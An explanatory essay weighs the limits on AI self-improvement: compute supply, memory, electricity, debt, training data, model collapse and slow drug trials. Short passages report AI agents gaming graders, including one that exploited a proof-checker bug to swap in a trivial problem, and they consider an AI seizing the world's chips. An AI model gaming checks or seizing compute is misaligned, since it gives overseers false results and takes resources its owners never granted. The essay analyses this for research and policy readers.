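The figure for energy on Earth, three thousand times today's supply, comes from simple multiplication. It equals about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Ordinary solar panels could not collect that much even if they covered every continent and ocean, and getting it from fusion would heat the planet far beyond what people can survive. The hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity starts from an estimate of 0.1 to 0.3% in early 2025, and Davidson and colleagues simply suppose that the share could rise to between 10 and 30%.

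Even if several of these guesses are badly wrong, the physical limit is very far above present machines. Removing ten of the 24 factors of ten would still let effective compute grow a hundred-trillion-fold, though how much capability that would bring is an open question. Davidson and colleagues deliberately leave out human constraints, and they warn that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physics does.

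## Whether computing power and electricity can be taken for granted

Physics allows effective compute to grow enormously, but an AI that needs more compute next month has to get it from the factories and power stations that already exist. Step 4 of the popular argument is that an AI can get more compute at will, which no buyer of AI chips can do today. Even companies with tens of billions of dollars to spend wait for chips, memory, buildings and grid connections.

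### How fast the supply grows

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That pace may not last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow to the same rate, because older chips will make up less and less of the total.

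Counting operations understates what newer chips can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, presumably because newer chips also move data faster. Supply can also jump. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in one quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. Because the chips were also more powerful, the total compute shipped doubled.

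A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Its chips also became more efficient, so its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's compute and kept up those rates would own all of it after eight years. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

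Stealing compute has the same limit. If an AI ran on a tenth of the world's AI chips and took over all the others, it would have ten times as much compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows by about that much in a year. The AI would then have to wait for new chips, and the owners of the stolen ones might unplug them.

Money alone doesn't guarantee a supply of computing power either. China has the world's second-largest economy and several leading AI companies, but the United States restricts exports of the best chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States.

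### Making more chips

Designing a chip is mostly mental work, which a superhuman AI could do very fast, but making it takes longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a factory can start producing a new design within weeks, but that producing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. New manufacturing technology takes many months to introduce, and a new factory takes years to build. They expect AI could shorten these delays by improving the technology.

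The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026 it announced it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more. TSMC also depends on suppliers that have queues. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

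A processor is also useless by itself. The manufacturer joins it to stacks of very fast memory in a step called packaging. Other companies then build the package into a server with power supplies, cooling and network links. The scarcest part limits production, however plentiful the others are. If processor output doubles but memory output rises by only half, the number of servers can rise by only half, unless each server uses less memory.

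### The memory shortage

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why AI needs so much fast memory, using the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes. The model generates text one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory repeatedly as it does so. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can move at most 576 terabytes a second, so each reading takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, but the chips also have to store and reread a record of each user's context, which can't be shared between users.

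Long contexts use up computing capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, as in some work by AI agents, they could write only 500 million a second.

Phones and ordinary computers use memory from the same industry. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026, the market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027.

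AI companies can outbid people who want a cheap phone for memory chips, but this only helps them for a while. If they already take half of the memory, taking all of it would only double their supply. Any further growth would have to come from new factories or designs that need less memory.

Demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand would catch up with capacity in about a year and a half even if capacity started at five times demand. The estimates are rough, since demand at the time could have been anywhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. A shortage would raise prices, and to get more compute, an AI would have to outbid the people already using that compute.

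### Buildings, grids and power stations

Chips can also arrive before there is anywhere to use them. An investor's blog post, *What if we run out of capacity*, quotes Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella as saying in October 2025 that chips might sit in inventory because he had no "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready.

A data centre usually takes two or three years to build. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, according to a 2025 estimate by the International Energy Agency. Builders can sometimes avoid the wait by using existing buildings and equipment. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis in about four months, partly by running portable gas turbines on the site. But such factories and turbines are in limited supply.

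According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double today's amount. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The IEA says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now supply, and some will never be built.

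By a rough estimate, this electricity would support about 20 times as much AI compute in 2030 as in 2025. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the increase by 2030 is 515, of which AI facilities would get about 386. If AI facilities used 100 in 2025 (an assumption for illustration), they would use 486 in 2030, or 4.9 times as much. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in years when its power capacity tripled, so its compute per watt rose by about a third each year. Five years at that rate would multiply compute per watt by 4.2, and 4.9 times 4.2 is about 20.

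Growth of 2.5-fold a year would give 98 times as much AI compute after five years. Starting from 50 or 150 terawatt-hours instead of 100 changes the estimate from 20 times to 37 or 15 times, still much less than 98. So either the growth of AI compute will slow down, or chips will have to gain efficiency faster than OpenAI's did, or the IEA's projection is too low. The projection assumes that governments keep to their stated policies, and a country that badly wanted more data centres could change its policies. Even so, a twentyfold increase in five years is very fast by the standards of any other industry.

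Electricity limits the amount of AI the world can run much more than it limits the training of a single model. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The eight-chip Nvidia server in the earlier comparisons can do at most 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each server ran at a fifth of that speed, about 8,300 of them could train a model of this size in three months. They would draw about 120 megawatts, not counting cooling, and use 0.26 terawatt-hours in total, about 0.05% of what data centres used in 2025. The rest went to running models for users, research, and ordinary internet services.

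### Borrowed money

Expanding computing power takes money. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is growth of a little over 1.5-fold a year, much slower than the 2.5-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues give for investment in AI hardware. Both figures can be right, because the cloud companies may also have moved money from ordinary servers to AI chips. But once nearly all the money goes to AI, their spending on AI can't grow faster than their total capital spending.

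Much of the money is borrowed. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, the Bank said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank also thought share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

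A financial crisis could stop the growth in spending within months, much faster than an electricity shortage could. But money is also the limit that a superhuman AI could remove most easily. An AI that did extremely valuable work would attract investors or could earn the money itself, but new transmission lines would still take time to build, however profitable the AI was.

Spending also can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, whatever investors think. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year, five more years of such growth would raise that to about $49 trillion a year, roughly two fifths of the world's current annual output. The world could afford more if AI made the economy much larger, but that would have to happen before the money was needed.

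### Five more years of growth

Growth in effective compute depends heavily on spending. If the yearly factors from Genewein and colleagues (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) all hold for five years, effective compute grows by a factor of (1.5 × 2.5 × 3)⁵, or about 180,000. If spending stays level, the factor is (1.5 × 3)⁵, or about 1,850. If nobody buys new chips, better hardware adds nothing, and the factor from algorithms alone is 3⁵, or 243.

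The figure for algorithms may be too low. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares models' capabilities with their training compute, and finds that reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute each year.

| What keeps growing | Growth in five years if algorithms improve threefold a year | Growth in five years if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 180,000 times | 5.8 million times |
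| Hardware and algorithms | 1,850 times | 59,000 times |
| Algorithms alone | 243 times | 7,800 times |

Under the electricity estimate above, physical compute would grow about twentyfold in five years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 5,000-fold. This is less than a thirtieth of what the three factors would give together, but still a very large increase.

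Genewein and colleagues are optimistic about what would happen if spending stopped growing. They expect the cost of the compute needed for a fixed task to fall at least fourfold every year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. But they allow that more advanced AIs might need much more compute. If so, a superintelligence could remain too expensive for anyone to run even after today's AI becomes available to almost everyone.

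All these calculations treat the three factors as independent, but they aren't, because researchers need compute to find out which new algorithms work. A company that stops buying chips will probably also discover fewer of them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this link into their forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do. Their model assumes the link is so strong that software alone could never produce runaway growth, so the forecasts show what would follow from a strong link but aren't evidence that the link is strong.

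Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stop growing, developers miss part of the gain from such methods. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow very much in that time.

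Much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and studied only the first stage of training, so the leading companies have probably gained more. But we would also expect a lower rate in small runs if many improvements work best at a large scale.

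Better algorithms also make AI more useful, which gives companies a reason to buy more chips. The three factors are therefore likely to speed up and slow down together. If spending stopped growing, the figure of 1,850 would probably be too high.

### What Anthropic says about its own compute

Recent figures from Anthropic make the supply of chips look less decisive. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), an essay on how AI companies could judge when to slow down. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all other models, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to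 train, and many took far fewer.

By the same calculation as for GPT-6 Astra, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 900 servers for three months. Those servers would contain roughly 7,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number that xAI set up in Memphis, and would use about 13 megawatts. Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. An AI that had Anthropic's methods and data might therefore need surprisingly little hardware to train a model like Claude.

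Anthropic's claim calls for some caution. One reader, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic also has a reason to play down training compute as a measure, since the essay argues about which measures should determine when companies slow down. But the claim is specific, and Anthropic knows its own figures, which outsiders have had to estimate.

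Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows that a model can improve without a larger first stage of training. Researchers judge that stage by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, better than o3's 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which made o3 much better at reasoning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the comparison shows that companies can use compute more effectively, not that they can do without it.

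Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Counting only the operations in a model's final training run excludes the experiments that led to it, most of which fail, and the compute used to produce training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute accounts for much of the company's recent speed-up. An AI that copied Anthropic's methods onto 7,000 chips could perhaps reproduce the company's last model, but it would have far fewer chips than Anthropic for the experiments needed to find a better one, and it is unclear whether better thinking could make up for that.

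Compute also does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Anthropic had the chips for the first stage of training its next leading model, but 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the company would put off that stage by at least six weeks to work on security and safety.

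## Limits from data and from experiments that take time

A developer with plenty of chips still needs data to train a model. A new network's weights start as random numbers, which contain no information about the world. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, so it can pick up only the facts and skills that have left some trace in that text.

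Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Developers lack quantity when they have good examples, such as encyclopedia articles, but want more. They lack quality when their examples show the right skill at too low a standard, such as proofs by students instead of mathematicians. They lack coverage when the data don't show a skill at all. For example, the web has plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but few step-by-step records of how an analyst built one.

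### When the text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of when developers will run out of human writing. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of this is good enough to train on. Training on the same text several times partly offsets this loss, because it can help a model as much as a dataset up to five times larger. With both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion after 4.2 years, in 2028. The full range was 2026 to 2032.

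That was the view in 2024, and training has not grown as the forecast assumed. Villalobos and colleagues expected that training a model on the whole stock of text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a fiftieth of that. But Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of text have already somewhat reduced what developers gain from a larger first stage of training.

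The shortage is worse outside English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets. If Chinese pages are as long as others, 1.3% of 510 trillion tokens is 6.6 trillion, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

### Practice tasks with automatic graders

Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning with tasks whose answers a program can check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. A typical task gives the model a program with a bug, lets it edit the code, and runs tests to check the fix. Another provides a copy of a spreadsheet application and compares the model's table with a reference solution. The model makes many attempts at each task. If all of them fail or all of them succeed, the model learns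 nothing about which approach is better, so developers look for tasks that it solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

Good tasks are expensive. Most cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on such material in a year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

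Money solves only part of the problem, because models find ways to pass the graders without solving the task. A model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the program in which somebody has already fixed it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality.

### Training on a model's own output

Training models repeatedly on text from earlier models can cause model collapse, a decline in their quality. This risk may limit a model's ability to supply its own training data, even though it can write as much text as its owner will pay for.

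Rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and the next model is trained on a sample of a thousand sentences. The chance that the sample never mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on such a sample will never mention the disease, and neither will its successors. Common things survive, so the output gets narrower with each generation.

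Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when language models are trained on text written by earlier models. They trained a small model, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one early model produced a continuation that mentioned a nonexistent St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance declined only slightly.

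Keeping all the original data works even better. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but not when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The larger dataset was not the main reason, since models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

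The researchers also proved how fast error grows in simple linear models. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, reaching a hundred times the first generation's error after a hundred generations. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total always stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error.

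A model's own output can still do harm when developers add it to the earlier data instead of replacing that data. With image models, accumulating the data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses vanished from the generated faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. But the experiments rule out the prediction that AI must get worse once the web fills with AI text, because developers can keep the text they already have.

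### What closed self-training can't do

Hector Zenil, who works on the theory of algorithms at King's College London, argued more generally that a system that trains on its own output in a closed loop must degrade, and that outside data must always make up some minimum share of each generation's training. In a revised version of the argument, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) call the claim about a minimum share too strong.

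They use a simple model in which each generation mixes a share *α* of real data with the output of the last:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = *αP* + (1 − *α*)*Q*ₜ

Here *P* is the true distribution of the data and *Q*ₜ is the distribution that generation *t* has learned. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *α*. If the share of real data falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after *n* rounds is 1/(*n* + 1) of the original, so it still approaches zero even though the share does too. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of its original size.

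What survives of the argument concerns imitation. Suppose a new model *R* learns only to predict the output of an old model *Q*. Its average loss is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

where *H*(*Q*) is the unpredictability of the old model's output, which the new one can't change, and *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the two models differ. *D* is never negative and is zero only if they are identical. The best possible result is therefore an exact copy. This is certainly correct, but it applies only to developers who train on everything a model writes without checking any of it. As soon as something independent picks out the better outputs, the new model can surpass the old one.

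### Why chess programs escape the problem

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and mastered it in about four hours. It saw no human games, yet it did not collapse, because the rules of chess, not the program, determine who has won. Zenil and colleagues give the same explanation for programs that write mathematical proofs, which a proof checker can reject, and programs that speed up code, which can be timed.

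AlphaZero could also produce better training data than its own first guesses. Its network suggests promising moves, a search looks several moves ahead and usually finds a stronger move, and the network then trains to suggest that move straight away. Genewein and colleagues think language models can do something similar. A model would work through a hard question at length, and its successor would train to give the improved answer at once.

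This works only if the improved answer is better. A program can check a chess move or a proof, but no program can reliably grade a legal strategy or the choice of a research topic, and even good checkers have flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap its problem for a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Some other agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott. If nobody had noticed, the false proofs could have ended up in a later model's training data.

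### The case that data will slow self-improvement

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article from July 2026, collects the reasons for doubting that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within a year. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that AI research requires many skills, such as designing experiments, choosing which ideas to pursue and running enormous computing clusters. People learn these skills from experience, and much of what they know exists only in their heads, so even a model that learned very efficiently would have nothing to learn them from.

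Companies could create the missing data, but Reed expects this to be slow. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he thinks recording enough would take months, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. He expects delays like these to add several years to the process.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions. The project needs experts in attacking AI systems, and there are very few of them. McIntyre says companies that try to expand this kind of work too quickly will "just produce slop".

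Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the cars have developed through cycles of practice and improvement, much as AlphaZero did, but over decades instead of hours. A car has to be safe before it can practise on a public road, whereas a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. But the example also gives the optimists an argument, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible.

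### Forethought's reply

In its September 2026 reply, Forethought concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research by itself, which is much of what Reed claims. It disagrees with Reed about what happens once AI matches human researchers. Forethought expects algorithms to then improve rapidly inside data centres, without many more chips. It argues that the quantity of data would not slow this much, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

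Data quality and coverage would cause more trouble. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and on things experts have made, such as complex software. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist.

AI would also have to learn its own inventions without a human literature. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, as well as the paper that introduced it. None of this material would exist for a technique that an AI invented last week. The AI could write a paper about it, but a model that needs many varied examples would learn little from one paper. An AI might therefore match people at using the methods it inherited but fall behind them again when using its own. Forethought calls this loss of ability a "paradigm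 tax".

The AI could make up for the lack of human data by writing millions of examples, which takes time and compute. Forethought argues that this would slow progress, but that progress would still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of human data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

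The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same from step to step. If the three steps took 1, 2 and 4 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. If each step also needed two months of new data from the outside world, no step could take less than two months. Forethought has a fair reason to expect a constant handicap, since every new technique starts with no published research on it, but it has no measurements of whether checking a superhuman AI's work would get harder at each stage.

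### Whether AI will learn to need less data

The reply relies even more on the premise that AI will invent a way to learn from far less data. People show that this is possible. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day has taken in about 146 million words by age 20. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, about 80,000 times as many. The person has also had twenty years of sight and touch to learn from, and a brain that evolution shaped. But the human genome holds at most about 800 megabytes of information, so evolution can't have built in much detailed knowledge. A good method of learning probably accounts for much of the difference.

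Even if a method exists, it can be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and every trial took place in the physical world. Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at inventing new approaches to learning. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much less data language models need now than they used to. It also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, as Patel and Han found in their small training runs. If so, developers may have become good at selecting human text without making models that need less of it.

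Forethought's strongest point is that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the training method behind AlphaZero works for both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. An AI could develop a new method on programming problems, then test it on accounting software and video games before anyone tried it on physical work. This would be a good test, but passing it would not show that the method would work in the physical world, where practice is slower and mistakes can do serious damage.

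If such a method existed, collecting enough examples of ordinary jobs might not take long. A thousand people who recorded their work for four months would produce more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to hand over such recordings, since what their staff know is often their main advantage over competitors. Physical skills are already becoming easier to record. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that one robotics company has used more than a million hours of human video and another project turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots.

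### Concepts that nobody has written down

An AI that had learned everything people know would still have to discover the rest. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, argues that computers only manipulate symbols, and that a being with experience must first turn the physical world into those symbols.

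They illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism.

No person could have done that either, since getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements. A fairer test would be whether the model could get from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to a law of gravity, as Newton did. Lerchner's argument also goes further than the example. Networks trained on raw images form some categories, such as edges and textures, without anyone describing them in words, though this is far from inventing calculus. The recent AI proofs show that models can find very strange constructions, but only within mathematics that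 people had already defined.

Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They also note that a barrier for each individual AI might not limit a large group of AIs, and that AIs could learn from sensors and experiments as well as text. New concepts would then need testing in the real world, where the speed of chemical reactions and cell growth limits how fast tests can run. If progress in AI depended on such discoveries, it could go no faster than experimental science.

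### A drug that AI found

In medicine, experiments can take a long time after an AI has done its thinking. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says AI identified both the protein the drug blocks and the molecule that blocks it. According to the medical news site AJMC, finding the candidate drug took 18 months, and the first human tests were complete 30 months after the search for a target protein began.

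In the next trial, 54 patients took the drug and 17 took a placebo. In the group that took 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks. This was encouraging, but the group had only 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. A side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred would also have a 58% chance of occurring in none of the 54.

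In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that finding a drug candidate takes 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic." Insilico announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in the final trial of rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The trial will have 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Each patient has to take part for a year, because the trial will measure how much lung capacity patients lose in 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

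An AI that found the candidate in an afternoon instead of 18 months would save at most half as much time as is still expected to pass between the first dose of the final trial and approval. It could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Suppose trials take six years and each candidate has a 10% chance of success. Testing ten at once gives a 65% chance that at least one works. If a better AI raised each candidate's chance to 50%, the chance that at least one works would rise to 99.9%, but patients would still wait six years.

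Some of the waiting comes from funding and regulation rather than biology. In 2020 the first Covid vaccine to complete a large trial went from a published virus genome to approval in Britain in under eleven months, because governments paid for overlapping trials and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Infections were also common, so the difference between vaccine and placebo showed up quickly. An AI might shorten other trials by finding an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that predicts how a patient will be doing a year later. But researchers can trust such a sign only after they have followed enough patients for the full year.

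Drugs against ageing take the longest to test. Transformer suggests that an AI might need 60 years to learn which ones work, and says that even Dario Amodei, who expects very fast progress, accepts that some experiments have to be done in sequence. Existing records that follow patients over decades could shorten the search, but they contain nothing about drugs that didn't exist at the time.

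## Whether these limits stop an AI from improving itself

Clinical trials take years, but an AI doing AI research can run most of its experiments on chips. Testing a small change to a training method may take hours, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Delays in the outside world therefore slow AI research much less than medical research. Step 5 of the popular argument, that an AI can improve itself without limit, is false if any limit exists. It is more useful to ask how fast an AI could improve before a limit stopped it.

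### The feedback model

Software becomes twice as efficient when it gets the same result from half as many operations. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling may take more work than the last.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. For efficiency to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The researchers now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes

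2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, all the doublings take equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Suppose *r* is about 2.06, so that each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third 2.9. Compared with the first doubling alone, ten doublings take

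1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ = (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ 0.3 = 3.24

times as long. That is about 19 months, and by then the software is 1,024 times as efficient. If nothing ever stopped the process, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. A ceiling at a thousandfold gain would therefore end the climb two or three weeks early, but it would not make the climb slow.

The result depends heavily on *r*:

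| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 9,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2.06 | 0.7 times | 1.6 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 1.3 years |

Nobody knows *r* precisely. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. They think there is about a 50% chance that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over software research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The 60% can exceed the 50% because a huge number of AI researchers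 would speed up research at first, even if *r* were below 1 and progress then slowed.

One way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives *r* = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. It also lists much higher and lower estimates for software efficiency. Tenfold annual growth would make *r* 2.1, while 1.5-fold growth, which one study found for small training runs, would make it 0.4.

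An AI that costs half as much to run can do twice as much work for the same money, but it isn't necessarily more intelligent. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that models like this one describe an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The difference matters if some research tasks still require people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which doing more of one kind of task can't easily make up for doing less of another. Cheaper AI then finishes its share of the work sooner, but the research can't be completed until people finish theirs. That delay remains until AI can do the remaining tasks too, and running more copies of the same AI doesn't give it that ability.

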